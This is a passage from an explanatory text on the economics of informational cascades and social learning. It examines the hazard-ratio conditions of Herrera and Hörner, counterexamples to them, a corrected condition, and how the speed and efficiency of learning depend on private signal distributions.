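L− = [1/l(c)] × F1(c)/F0(c) = 1/K(c), where K(x) = l(x) × F0(x)/F1(x).

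H is the hazard ratio and K is the failure ratio. The term "hazard ratio" comes from the study of lifetimes. If x is the age at which a machine breaks down, the hazard function f(x)/[1 − F(x)] is the rate of breakdown at age x among machines that have survived to that age. H(x) is the hazard function in state 1 divided by the hazard function in state 0. Statisticians already used the property that H rises with x, which they called "ageing faster", before Herrera and Hörner applied it to herding.

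Under the increasing hazard ratio property (IHRP), a lower cutoff c means a lower H(c). Higher odds L before action 1 lower the cutoff, so the odds after it, L+ = 1/H(c), are higher. IHRP is therefore equivalent to the rule that higher odds before action 1 always give higher odds after it. The increasing failure ratio property (IFRP) is the corresponding rule for action 0.

The rule can fail because when a crowd already leans towards state 1, people take action 1 on a wider range of signals, which makes the action weaker evidence. IHRP holds if the crowd's initial lean always outweighs this loss of evidence.

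### Why the belief stays inside

At the upper edge of the cascade region, L = 1/l(0) for signals between 0 and 1. The cutoff there is the lowest possible signal, so everyone takes action 1 and seeing it doesn't change the odds. Because the edge is a fixed point, if L+ rises with L, odds below the edge stay below it after action 1. So action 1 can't carry the belief into the upper part of the cascade region. Action 0 can't either, since by the overturning principle it leaves the odds at 1 or below.

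IFRP likewise keeps the belief from crossing the lower edge. With both properties, no single action can move a belief from between the edges to outside them, so a belief that starts between them stays there after any number of actions. If the first person's choice depends on their signal, so does everyone else's.

Smith and Sørensen's bounded example, with density 1 in state 0 and ½ + x in state 1, shows this in its simplest form. The hazard ratio is (1 + 2x)/(2 + x), which rises from ½ to 1. In the lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen, the updating rules for this example are straight lines, which for equal stakes are

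L+ = ¾L + ½ and L− = ¼L + ½.

The first line meets L+ = L at the upper edge, 2, and each action 1 moves L a quarter of the remaining distance toward 2. The second line meets L− = L at the lower edge, 2/3, and each action 0 moves L three quarters of the remaining distance toward 2/3.

Herrera and Hörner's example of fading is a symmetric family with densities 2αx + (1 − α) in state 1 and 2α(1 − x) + (1 − α) in state 0. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how informative the signals are. At α = ½, the edges are at odds of 3 and 1/3, and an unbroken run of action 1 raises the public odds from 1 to 1.67, then 2.14, then 2.46, but never to 3. At α = 1, the upper edge is infinite and the family is the earlier unbounded example.

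The theorem also includes the converse, that if either property fails, some combination of public belief and private signal will start a cascade. Ban and Koren (2020), in *A Practical Approach to Social Learning*, and Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, dispute this converse, but the part of the theorem that rules out cascades is not in dispute.

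### The least optimistic investor

Herrera and Hörner treat action 1 as an investment and explain IHRP through the person who only just decides to invest. The hazard function at the cutoff measures how common such people are among investors. Under IHRP, as the public belief rises and the cutoff falls, they become less common among investors in state 1 relative to state 0.

The calculus shows what this person has to do with the odds. Suppose the cutoff falls slightly because L has risen. The rise in L pushes the odds after an investment up, in proportion to l′(x)/l(x), the rate at which signals around the cutoff change in strength. But the new investors have weaker signals than the old ones, and they are a bigger addition to the pool of investors in state 0 than in state 1. This pushes the odds after an investment down, in proportion to the gap between the two hazard functions, h0(x) − h1(x).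 H rises at x if

l′(x)/l(x) > h0(x) − h1(x).

The property may therefore fail where the likelihood ratio is nearly flat, so that many people have signals of almost the same strength. A small rise in the public belief then turns a large group of reluctant people into investors all at once, which makes an investment much less informative.

### One investment that ends all learning

Herrera and Hörner's counterexample has smooth signals with this kind of bunching. The signal x lies between 0 and 1, with densities

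f1(x) = 1 and f0(x) = (3/2)(1 − x²).

The likelihood ratio is 2/[3(1 − x²)]. It starts at 2/3 and barely changes at first, so the upper edge of the cascade region is at odds of 3/2 and many signals are nearly as strong as the strongest evidence against state 1. The distributions are F1(x) = x and F0(x) = x(3 − x²)/2. After cancelling common factors, the hazard ratio is

H(x) = (x + 2)/(3x + 3),

which falls from 2/3 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1.

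Suppose the public odds are 4/3, a belief of 57 percent in state 1. The cutoff is x = 1/3, where the likelihood ratio is 3/4. A person invests with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 14/27 in state 0, so an investment multiplies the odds by 9/7 and takes them to 12/7, past the edge at 3/2. The next person's worst possible signal multiplies 12/7 by 2/3, which leaves 8/7, so they invest whatever their signal, and so does everyone after them.

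People with signals below the cutoff have likelihood ratios between 0.67 and 0.75, hardly different from one another. They make up a third of the population in state 1 and 48 percent in state 0. An investment rules out this whole group at once, and so it is still substantial evidence when the belief is close to the edge. In a crowd where learning fades, hardly anyone is left to rule out by that stage. (The inequality above also fails at this cutoff: the left side is 0.75 and the right side 1.07.)

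Because H decreases over the whole range, higher odds before an investment mean lower odds after it. The later odds equal 3/2 only when the earlier odds are at the edge, so an investment from anywhere below the edge moves the odds above it. The table compares this with Smith and Sørensen's example.

| Public odds before action 1 | Odds after it, Smith and Sørensen's signals (edge at 2) | Odds after it, falling hazard ratio (edge at 1.5) |
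|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1.2 | 1.40 | 1.77 |
| 1.4 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.56 |

With a falling hazard ratio, the first investment is always the last informative action. Each refusal before it adds exactly 1/3 to the odds against state 1. In state 1, somebody is certain to invest eventually. The crowd then settles on the right action, but its odds never exceed 2, a belief of two thirds. If the state is 0 and the public odds start at 4/3, the first person invests with probability 52 percent, and the chance that somebody ever invests is about 75 percent. Once somebody does, everyone after them also wrongly invests. In the other 25 percent of cases, nobody ever invests and the belief converges to the truth.

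That last outcome is possible because the signals in this example are bounded in one direction only. Evidence for state 1 can be arbitrarily strong, since f0 drops to zero at x = 1. The example therefore falls outside the theorem, which assumes that signals are bounded on both sides and that neither density comes close to zero. Herrera and Hörner show that H cannot fall over the whole range when signals are bounded on both sides. In that case, H equals l(0), which is below 1, at the lowest signal and 1 at the highest, so it has to rise somewhere.

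A cascade can still start when the hazard ratio falls over only part of the range. Keep f1 = 1 and change the other density to f0(x) = (10 − 9x²)/7, which never drops below 1/7. The likelihood ratio then runs from 0.7 to 7, and the upper edge is at public odds of 1.43. The hazard ratio falls until x is about 0.6 and rises after that. From even odds, one investment takes the public odds to 1.64 and starts a cascade. The same happens from any starting odds between 0.37 and the edge. From lower odds, an investment leaves the public odds below the edge and learning continues. So the cascade in Herrera and Hörner's example doesn't depend on its one-sided signals.

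### Signals with a few possible values

A signal with finitely many values is the extreme case of bunching, and it always violates the property. In the binary model with p = 0.7, an investment reveals a high signal whenever the public odds are between 0.43 and 2.33, so it multiplies them by 2.33. The odds after an investment therefore rise with the odds before it, reaching almost 5.44 just below the upper edge of that range. At the edge, people with low signals start to invest too, so an investment reveals nothing and the odds after it are only 2.33.

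When a signal can take more than two values, there are more points at which a small change in the public belief sharply changes what an action reveals. Suppose that a signal is low, medium or high with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in state 1 and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in state 0. If the public odds of state 1 are 0.99, only a person with a high signal invests, and an investment raises the odds to 2.48. If the odds are 1.01, a person with a medium signal also invests, so an investment raises the odds only to 1.62, even though they started slightly higher.

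The last cliff leads to a cascade, though not every cliff does. Just below the upper edge, only people with the lowest signal still refuse. That signal has a fixed, positive probability, so an investment multiplies the odds by a fixed factor above 1 and carries them past the edge. In the three-valued example, the edge is at 2.5 and the factor is 1.6, so an investment starts a cascade from any odds between 1.56 and 2.5.

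With finitely many signal values, a cascade is also certain to start eventually. An action can multiply the odds by only finitely many factors, and none of them is 1 while people still respond to their signals. The steps therefore can't shrink towards zero, as they do when learning fades. Since the belief must converge, it has to enter the cascade region.

This makes the result fairly sensitive to detail. Suppose people can read Smith and Sørensen's smooth signals only to the nearest tenth of the range, so that there are ten possible values. The edge then moves from 2 to 1.82. Starting from even odds, an unbroken run of action 1 takes the public odds to 1.25, 1.44, 1.58, 1.66, 1.74 and 1.83. The sixth value is past the edge, so learning stops there. With the smooth signals, the first three odds are the same to two decimals, but after six actions the odds are 1.82 and still rising.

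### The borderline case and the familiar distributions

Suppose the signal is how long a machine runs before its first fault, and that this time is exponentially distributed, with an average of two years for a good machine and one year for a bad one. With an exponential distribution, a machine that has run for three years is as likely to fail in the next week as a new one of the same type. The hazard functions are therefore constant, at 1/2 for a good machine and 1 for a bad one, so their ratio H is 1/2 for every signal. An investment then takes the public odds to 2, whatever they were before.

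Odds of 2 are also the upper edge. The next person would hesitate only if their machine had failed the moment they switched it on, which has probability zero, so everyone invests and learning stops. Herrera and Hörner call this a "knife edge case". If H were any higher, the belief would stay below the edge, and if H were any lower, the belief would jump past it.

They also list common distributions for which H strictly rises, including the normal distribution with a different mean in each state, the gamma, chi and chi-squared distributions, and the power distributions F(x) = x^θ. The list is less informative than it looks, because with normal, gamma, chi and chi-squared signals the likelihood ratio takes every positive value, so signals are unbounded and no cascade could start anyway.

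The power distributions are on the list because their H rises, but their K is constant. If F1(x) = x² and F0(x) = x, then K(x) = 2, and every refusal takes the public odds to exactly 1/2, which is the lower edge. Smith and colleagues use this pair in an example where a professor and then a student choose between two kinds of research paper. If the professor picks the less ambitious kind, the student's belief that ambitious work is the better choice falls to one third, however high it was before, and the student follows. One refusal is therefore enough to start a cascade even though the distribution satisfies IHRP, so both properties are needed to rule cascades out.

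Familiar distributions are therefore a poor guide to how common cascades are. When signals are bounded on both sides, the clear cases of fading are families like the symmetric one above and the one behind the halving rule, for which H(x) = e^(−a(1−x)) and K(x) = e^(ax) both rise throughout.

### What Smith and Sørensen had already seen

The link between cascades and updating is older than the hazard-ratio condition. According to Smith and colleagues, Smith and Sørensen found in 2000, while discussing bounded signals, that a cascade can start after the first person only if the odds after an action fail to rise with the odds before it. In *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (2005), five years before Herrera and Hörner's first version, Smith and Sørensen gave a condition on signals that prevents this failure. They needed it to study how people should choose if they cared about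 those who come later, and they noted that the standard discrete signals generally violate it.

Bayes' rule becomes addition on the log scale, so a person's log odds are the public log odds plus the log likelihood ratio of their signal. The condition is that this log likelihood ratio has a strictly log-concave density, which means that the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere. Such a density has a single peak and no gaps.

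An observer who sees an investment knows that the investor's log odds were above zero. When the public log odds rise, everyone's log odds rise by the same amount. People who were just below zero now invest, which pulls down the average log odds among investors, while existing investors become more confident, which pushes it up. If the density of log odds is log-concave, the shift makes higher values relatively more common throughout the range, including above zero, so the average among investors rises. If many people were clustered just below zero, the shift could bring them all in and lower the average. In Herrera and Hörner's counterexample, the density of the log likelihood ratio is far from log-concave, because it grows without limit as the ratio approaches its lowest value.

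Smith and colleagues later proved that log-concavity is necessary and sufficient for beliefs to rise with the prior when people may have any number of actions, including intermediate ones taken only over a middle range of beliefs. With only two actions, a weaker condition is enough. For the signals behind the halving rule, the logarithm of the density is a straight line, so the density is not strictly log-concave. If there were an intermediate action, the belief after it could be the same for a range of priors. But with only two actions, the belief does rise with the prior, and no cascade can start. Herrera and Hörner conclude that log-concavity is stronger than IHRP and "arguably more complicated to verify".

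Much of the idea was therefore in place before 2010. Herrera and Hörner's contribution was to reduce it to two ratios that anyone can compute from the signal distributions, and to show with an explicit example that smooth signals can stop learning after one action. (The hazard ratio also matters when people can't see refusals, which is a problem they had worked on earlier.)

### No cascade, and still no learning

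Ruling out cascades does little to improve the crowd's accuracy. Smith and Sørensen's bounded example satisfies both properties, so every person's action carries some information. Starting from even odds, the public odds converge to 2 or to 2/3. The same martingale calculation as for the halving rule gives a one in four chance of a wrong herd in state 0 and a one in two chance in state 1. If the two states are equally likely, the crowd settles on the right action 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.25 percent for the first person, who has nobody to watch.

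A cascade can leave people slightly better informed than fading learning does. It usually starts when an action moves the belief past the edge, where it stays. Without cascades, the belief converges exactly to the edge, so a crowd whose learning only fades is right as rarely as possible for a given pair of edges. This supports Herrera and Hörner's warning that the absence of cascades does not imply learning.

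## Is the hazard-ratio condition really necessary?

The disputed half of Herrera and Hörner's theorem is the claim that a cascade is possible whenever H or K stops rising somewhere. Ban and Koren found counterexamples in which the hazard ratio falls over part of its range but no cascade can start.

### A falling hazard ratio without a cascade

In their family of signals, each person receives a recommendation for one of the two actions. The recommendation is correct with probability q, which varies from person to person. Each person knows their own q, but everyone else knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are equal, this is the binary model.

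Suppose the upper limit is 0.8. The strongest evidence against state 1 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the upper edge of the cascade region is at public odds of 4. The table shows how an investment (action 1) changes the public odds for two values of the lower limit.

| Public odds before an investment | Odds after it, lower limit 0.56 | Odds after it, lower limit 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
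| 1 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| 1.27 | 2.70 | 3.36 |
| 1.38 | 2.69 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 3.74 |

With a lower limit of 0.56, an investment at odds of 1.38 leads to slightly lower odds than an investment at 1.27, so these signals violate IHRP. Up to odds of 1.27, everyone with an unfavourable recommendation refuses. Above 1.27, people with the least reliable unfavourable recommendations start to invest. This makes an investment weaker evidence, which slightly outweighs the higher starting odds. But an investment never takes the odds past 4, and it brings them near 4 only if they were already close.

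With a lower limit of 0.65, every recommendation is at least 65 percent reliable. At public odds of 1.8, an investment still proves that the investor's recommendation was favourable, and a favourable recommendation that reliable is enough to start a cascade. The same happens at any odds between about 1.52 and 2.21.

Ban and Koren computed that cascades become possible once the lower limit reaches about 0.620. IHRP already fails from about 0.549, so for lower limits between these two values the theorem predicts cascades that cannot happen. Ban and Koren (2021), in *Mutual Insurance and Delegation in Sequential Fundraising*, later derived an exact formula. If the upper limit is Q, cascades are possible when the lower limit is at least

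1 / (1 + √[(1 − Q²)/(Q(2 − Q))]).

This gives 0.534 for Q = 0.6, 0.620 for Q = 0.8 and 0.695 for Q = 0.9.

### Does the counterexample break the theorem's own rules?

Herrera and Hörner assume that signals fill a whole interval, with a density that never comes close to zero. Ban and Koren's family has a gap in the middle. With a lower limit of 0.56, no signal has a likelihood ratio between 0.79 and 1.27. Someone defending the theorem could therefore argue that the example is outside the theorem's scope.

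Ban and Koren anticipated this and offered a second example with the hole filled in. Half of all signals come from the same family as before. The rest are spread evenly over the hole, with a likelihood ratio of 1 − ε in its lower half and 1 + ε in its upper half. Their choice of ε = 0.9999 doesn't work, because it gives signals in the lower half a likelihood ratio of 0.0001. Those signals are then much stronger evidence against state 1 than the signals below them, while the theorem assumes that higher signals are always stronger evidence for state 1.

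A smaller ε mostly repairs the example. Any value up to about 0.21 keeps the signals in the right order. At ε = 0.2, H falls from 0.63 to 0.51 across the lower half of the hole, and there is still no cascade. However, the theorem requires the likelihood ratio to rise strictly, and it is now flat within each half.

A cleaner counterexample uses signals that appear in *Moral Inversion* for a different purpose. Let p be the belief in state 1 that a person starting from even odds would hold after seeing only their own signal. Averaged over the two states, p has a bell-shaped density proportional to e^(−64(p − 1/2)²), cut off at 1/16 and 15/16. These signals meet all the theorem's assumptions because they are smooth and bounded, higher signals are always stronger evidence for state 1, and the density is positive everywhere between the cutoffs.

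They narrowly violate IHRP. An investment raises a public belief of 15 percent to 54.0 percent, but it raises a public belief of 20 percent to only 53.7 percent.

*Moral Inversion* proves that symmetric signals never produce a cascade if the density of p doesn't increase as p moves away from one half, so no cascade can start here. An investment reveals that the investor's p was above some cutoff. Since strong signals are no more common than weak ones, the average p among investors is at most halfway between the cutoff and the highest possible value. At public odds of 4, for example, the cutoff is 0.2 and the average is at most 0.569, so an investment can raise the odds only to about 5.3, which is well below the edge at 15. The same bound keeps the odds below the edge from every other starting point.

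The bell-shaped signals show that IHRP doesn't determine whether asymptotic learning occurs for continuous signals on a compact domain, even when they meet the theorem's technical conditions. Ban and Koren accept that it does, despite their second example.

### Where the proof slips

Herrera and Hörner's argument for the disputed half is short. If IHRP fails, then over some range of public odds, higher odds before an investment lead to lower odds after it. They choose the cost of investing so that the upper edge lies in this range, and start the public odds just below that edge. An investment should then move the odds past it.

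This would work if changing the cost moved the edge and left everything else alone. To see what else moves, let r be the odds of state 1 at which a person is just willing to invest. If investing costs 0.6 and pays 1 in state 1, a person needs a belief of at least 60 percent, so r = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In general, r is the cost divided by one minus the cost. (With the equal stakes used so far, r = 1.)

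A person at the cutoff c is now indifferent when l(c)L = r, so the public odds before the action are L = r/l(c). Putting this into the updating formula gives

odds after an investment = r/H(c).

The upper edge is where even a person with the lowest possible signal, x₀, is willing to invest:

upper edge = r/l(x₀).

Dividing one by the other gives

(odds after an investment)/(upper edge) = l(x₀)/H(c).

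The cost cancels out, because a higher cost raises the edge and the odds before and after an investment in the same proportion. With Ban and Koren's signals, which have limits of 0.56 and 0.8, doubling r moves the edge from 4 to 8. The investment that took the odds from 1.27 to 2.70 now takes them from 2.55 to 5.41, which is still about a third short of the edge.

*Moral Inversion* proves the same scaling as a lemma. If we divide all odds by r, a single updating rule covers every payoff, so changing the payoff affects people's behaviour exactly as changing their starting belief would.

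The original argument also relies on the edge being a fixed point, which is true of the real edge but not of an arbitrary point in the range where the odds after an investment are falling.

### The corrected condition

At the lowest signal, F1 and F0 are both zero, so H(x₀) = l(x₀). By the last formula, an investment therefore moves the public odds past the upper edge exactly when H(c) is below H(x₀). This means an upward cascade can start from some belief between the edges if H ever drops below H(x₀), but a dip that stays above H(x₀) doesn't make one possible.

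In Ban and Koren's example with a lower limit of 0.56, H starts at 0.25, rises to 0.372, dips to 0.370 and then rises to 1. With a lower limit of 0.65, H also starts at 0.25, but it rises to about 0.27 and then falls to 0.20, and this drop allows a cascade.

If H returns exactly to its starting value, an investment moves the public belief onto the edge itself, and learning stops there too, as in the exponential example.

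For refusals (action 0), the condition is the mirror image. Let x₁ be the highest signal. The odds after a refusal are r/K(c), and the lower edge is r/l(x₁). Since F1 and F0 both equal 1 at x₁, K(x₁) = l(x₁), so a refusal pushes the odds below the lower edge exactly when K(c) > K(x₁). A downward cascade therefore requires K to exceed K(x₁) somewhere, and K can rise and fall without causing one if it stays below K(x₁).

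The level of H matters here, not its slope at the cutoff. Herrera and Hörner's example doesn't show the difference because its H falls over the whole range. In the altered version with signals bounded at both ends, H starts at 0.7, falls to about 0.61 near x = 0.6, and doesn't get back to 0.7 until x is about 0.91. Between 0.6 and 0.91, H is rising but still below 0.7, and an investment at any of these cutoffs starts a cascade.

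The corrected condition also covers unbounded signals. If evidence against state 1 can be arbitrarily strong, H starts at zero and cannot go lower, so an upward cascade is impossible.

Ban and Koren reached essentially the same inequality by applying Bayes' rule directly, without finding the error in the original proof. Their theorem says that an upward cascade requires some signal x with H(x) no greater than l(x₀), and that one is possible if H(x) is strictly smaller. It has the advantage of covering discrete signals as well as continuous ones. But for smooth signals the first condition rules nothing out, because the lowest signal always satisfies it with equality. Leaving out the lowest signal and treating ties as above closes the gap between the two conditions.

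*Moral Inversion* proves an equivalent condition for symmetric signals without atoms (no single likelihood ratio has positive probability). It describes the hazard-ratio conditions only as "sufficient". Similarly, Smith and colleagues treat a failure of beliefs to rise with the prior as necessary for a later cascade, but do not call it sufficient.

### How far past the edge

The same formula shows how far an investment can push the public odds past the edge. The largest possible ratio of the odds to the edge is H(x₀) divided by the smallest value of H. In the altered example this is 0.7/0.61, or about 1.15, so a cascade can leave the odds at most about 15 percent above the edge. This maximum depends only on the signals, not on the cost of investing.

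Overshooting can reverse the effect of an incentive. In *Moral Inversion*, people choose which of two accounts of an event to endorse, and they get an extra payoff for endorsing one of them, whether or not it is true. If beliefs never pass the edge, a larger extra payoff always makes a false consensus on the favoured account more likely. But in one of the paper's examples, each person sees a test result that is 75 percent accurate with probability 2/7 and 90 percent accurate with probability 5/7. When the other account is true, raising the extra payoff from 3/7 to 7/13 lowers the chance of a false consensus on the favoured account from 16.3 to 15.6 percent.

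At the lower payoff, a first endorsement of the favoured account starts a cascade immediately. At the higher payoff, people with moderate evidence against that account endorse it too, so the endorsement is weaker evidence and the next person still pays attention to their own test. The result doesn't depend on having only four possible signals, since replacing each signal with a narrow band of continuous signals leaves every probability unchanged. A large enough increase in the payoff has the usual effect of making a false consensus more likely, as it is at 3/4 compared with 3/7.

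### What can be saved

IHRP is still an exact condition for something. Suppose a laboratory repeats each test until the reading is at least some level t, and reports only that reading. Everyone knows this policy, but nobody sees how many tests the laboratory repeated. The reported signals then follow the original distributions truncated below t.

This cut leaves H unchanged at every signal x above t. In state 1, it divides both the density f1(x) and the probability 1 − F1(x) of a higher signal by 1 − F1(t), so their ratio, the hazard function, stays the same. The same is true in state 0. In the machine example, machines still running at five years break down at the same rate whether the records start with new machines or with machines that have already lasted three years.

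The cut does change the lowest signal, which is now t, so an upward cascade is possible if H drops to H(t) or below at some signal above t. If H does not rise over some stretch of the original distribution, we can make a cascade possible by cutting at the start of that stretch. If H rises throughout, no cut makes one possible. IHRP is therefore exactly the condition that rules out an upward cascade however many of the lowest signals we remove.

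The full set of bell-shaped signals never produces a cascade, but a truncated set can. Suppose we remove every signal that would leave a person who started from even odds with a belief in state 1 below 80 percent. The remaining signals were all strong evidence for state 1 before the removal, but now that everyone has one, the weakest of them count as evidence against it. With equal stakes, the upper edge is now at public odds of 1.16. If the public odds are 0.82, an investment raises them to 1.17, which is just past the edge, and learning stops.

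IFRP has the corresponding meaning for downward cascades. Cutting off the highest signals doesn't change K on the remaining signals, so K increases everywhere if and only if no such cut makes a downward cascade possible.

Truncating the distribution provides the freedom that Herrera and Hörner tried to get from the cost of investing. They came close to this argument when they remarked that IHRP amounts to higher signals remaining better news "conditional on truncations". In their theorem, they also claim only that, when a property fails, a cascade occurs for some "public belief and private signal". This claim is true if that wording lets us truncate the original distribution, but false for a fixed distribution. In the fixed case, the test is whether H ever returns to its starting value or K reaches its final value early.

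## What kind of private information guarantees that the truth is found?

Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that when everyone wants the same thing, asymptotic learning occurs if and only if signals are unbounded. With bounded signals, the public belief never reaches the truth, whether learning stops or only fades. If tastes differ, even unbounded signals may not be enough. The condition concerns only which signals are possible, so very strong signals can be as rare as one in a billion.

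To prove it, suppose first that signals are unbounded. However high or low the public odds L are, some signals are strong enough to outweigh them, so both actions remain possible and both carry information. The public belief always converges, but it can't converge to a value at which actions still carry information, so its limit must be certainty in one of the states. The 1/K bound on the odds against the truth rules out certainty in the wrong state, so the public belief converges to certainty in the true state.

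Bounded signals, by contrast, hold the public odds between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, so certainty is out of reach.

When evidence can be arbitrarily strong in only one direction, the outcome differs between the two states. In the lecture slides *Lecture 15*, Pei (2022) gives the one-sided version of the theorem: in state 1, the chance that the nth person is right tends to 1 exactly when evidence for state 1 can be arbitrarily strong. In Herrera and Hörner's example with a falling hazard ratio, only evidence for state 1 can be arbitrarily strong. When the state is 1, people are sure to end up acting correctly, but they never become certain that the state is 1.

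### Why a wrong run has to end

Bayes' rule gives a more direct view of what unbounded signals do. Suppose the crowd starts at even odds and the first n people all take action 0. Let R be the odds of state 0 after this run. Then

chance of the run in state 1 = (chance of the run in state 0) / R.

The chance on the right-hand side is never more than 1. With unbounded signals, R grows without limit as the run gets longer, so the chance of an endless wrong run is zero. With bounded signals, R stays below a fixed limit. A right run always has some chance of lasting forever, so in this case a wrong run does too.

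The effect of a wrong action can be calculated exactly in the example with densities 2x in state 1 and 2(1 − x) in state 0. If the state is 1, action 0 is wrong. When the odds of state 0 are R, the cutoff is c = R/(1 + R). The distributions are F1(x) = x² and F0(x) = x(2 − x), so each action 0 multiplies R by (2 − c)/c, which equals (R + 2)/R. Each wrong action therefore adds 2 to the odds of state 0, just as each action 1 adds 2 to the odds of state 1.

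After n − 1 wrong actions, the cutoff is 1 − 1/(2n), and the nth person takes action 0, which is also wrong, with probability (1 − 1/(2n))². Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of n wrong actions in a row. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) calculated in the *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* that this chance is close to 1/(πn) when n is large.

| Length of the opening run | Odds of the state it favours | Chance of the run if the action is right | Chance of the run if the action is wrong |
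|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 70.3% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 21 | 65.2% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 201 | 63.8% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 63.7% | 0.03% |

The right-hand column falls to zero, while the column beside it levels off at 2/π. In a right run, the chances of dissent add up to 0.41 over the infinite line. In a wrong run, they add up to 2.5 over the first ten people and 7.1 over the first thousand, and the total grows without limit.

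### Strong but bounded signals

The crowd's accuracy changes continuously at the theorem's boundary between bounded and unbounded signals. Let m be the likelihood ratio of the strongest possible evidence against state 1. In state 0, a wrong herd requires the public odds to end up at 1/m or higher. By the 1/K bound, at most a fraction m of crowds can get there from even odds, so the chance of a wrong herd approaches zero as m does. The same argument works in state 1.

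In Herrera and Hörner's symmetric family, α sets how informative the signals are, and the family approaches the unbounded example as α rises to 1. The belief converges to an edge, so the chance of a wrong herd is exactly (1 − α)/2.

| α | Strongest likelihood ratio | Chance of a wrong herd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.5% |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 |

The last two crowds are also hard to tell apart from their actions. After ten matching actions, the public odds are 19.8 when α = 0.99 and 21 when α = 1. Whether signals are unbounded affects the outcome in an endless line, but it makes almost no difference for the first few dozen people.

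How often people receive strong signals matters much more. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) describes a crowd in which a few people receive conclusive proof of the state and everyone else has a signal that is right two times in three. Everyone copies the first person until someone receives proof that the first person was wrong. If one person in a thousand has proof, the first person is wrong about a third of the time, and the crowd then stays wrong for a thousand people on average. The theorem guarantees that this crowd learns the truth, but for a long time it behaves like the binary crowd, which may never learn it.

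### How fast the belief rises

If people could see one another's signals, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth would grow in proportion to the number of people, because each signal adds the same amount on average. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) prove in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* that it always grows more slowly when people see only actions.

As in a fading herd, each further matching action adds less to the log odds than the one before, because dissent becomes rarer. With unbounded signals, each one adds roughly the chance that the person would have dissented in the other state, which shrinks to zero as the public belief approaches certainty.

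How quickly it shrinks depends on the tails of the signal distribution, that is, on how common very strong signals are. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that the growth can come as close to proportional as one likes. For some signals the log odds after t people grow at least as fast as t/log t. With normally distributed signals, whose tails are very thin, they grow only like the square root of log t. If the mean is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, and the standard deviation is σ in both, the log odds in state 1 approach

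(2√2/σ) × √(log t)

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

When σ = 2, a single signal points the right way 69 percent of the time. If people can see earlier signals, the log odds of the truth rise by 0.5 per person on average, and it takes about nine people to reach odds of 99 to 1. If they can see only earlier actions, reaching the same odds takes an unbroken run of about 12,000 right actions, and a run of a million brings the odds only to about 260 to 1.

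In the earlier unbounded example, the public belief reaches odds of 99 to 1 after 49 correct actions. If the crowd were wrong at those odds, the next person would have a 2 percent chance of going against it in that example, and about a 0.002 percent chance with normal signals. Normal signals, the standard choice in applied work, are also unbounded, but a crowd learns extremely slowly from them.

### Counting the mistakes

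With unbounded signals, only finitely many people choose wrongly. The expected number may still be infinite, just as a lottery with only finite prizes can have an infinite expected prize. In the example above, the chance that the first n people are all wrong is about 1/(πn). The sum of these chances over all n is infinite, so the expected number of people who choose wrongly before the first correct choice is infinite.

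Rosenberg and Vieille call learning efficient if the expected number of wrong choices is finite. In the main paper, *On the Efficiency of Social Learning* (2019), they give an exact test for it. Let F(q) be the chance that a person who starts from even odds and sees only their own signal ends up with a belief in state 1 of at most q, averaged over the two states. The expected number of wrong choices in state 0 is finite if and only if

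∫ 1/F(q) dq, taken from 0 to 1, is finite.

For state 1, the test uses 1 − F(q) in place of F(q).

Pei asks in the slides what this integral means economically, and the derivation suggests an answer. Suppose that the state is 0, that everyone so far has wrongly taken action 1, and that the public belief in state 0 has fallen to a small number q. The next person breaks the run with probability about 2F(q), and if they don't, the log odds of state 1 rise by about the same amount. Lowering q by a small amount dq raises the log odds by dq/q, which takes about dq/(2qF(q)) people. The chance that a wrong run ever gets this far is roughly proportional to q. Multiplying the number of people by this chance cancels the q and leaves dq/(2F(q)), up to a constant. So the integral adds up the number of people who act at each level of the public belief, weighted by the chance that a wrong run gets there.

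This counts only the opening run, and a crowd may go wrong again later. But after any right action there is at least some fixed chance that nobody will ever choose wrongly again, so a large number of wrong runs is unlikely. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that long sequences of switches are exponentially unlikely for every signal distribution. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be infinite only because of the length of the runs.

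For many distributions, F(q) is roughly proportional to q^α when q is small. A small exponent α means strong signals are fairly common. The integral is finite if α is below 1 and infinite if α is 1 or more. In the example with densities 2x and 2(1 − x), F(q) = q, so α is 1, the smallest value for which the integral is infinite.

The next table shows how much the exponent affects the average number of people who choose wrongly before anyone chooses correctly. Private beliefs in the table follow a beta distribution with density proportional to [q(1 − q)]^(α−1).

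| α | Among the first thousand people | Among the first million | In an endless line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | infinite |
| 2 | 10 | 290 | infinite |

With α = 1, the expected number of mistakes is infinite for an endless line, but it grows by only 2.2 each time the line becomes a thousand times longer. The crowd with rare conclusive signals passes the test, and its expected number of mistakes is finite, at about 333. For any population that could exist, the crowd that fails the test does far better than the one that passes, so the test is a poor way to rank real lines, even though it is exact for endless ones.

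Normal signals fail the formal test, and they also allow long runs of mistakes. With σ = 2, the opening run of wrong choices includes, on average, more than 2,000 of the first million people. If the two states share a mean and differ only in variance, the result depends on the ratio of the variances. For example, two machines might cut rods to the same average length, but one is more erratic. A rod that is far too long or too short can be overwhelming evidence for the erratic machine, but no rod is overwhelming evidence for the steady one. Rosenberg and Vieille show that when the rods come from the erratic machine, learning is efficient if and only if its variance is more than twice the other's.

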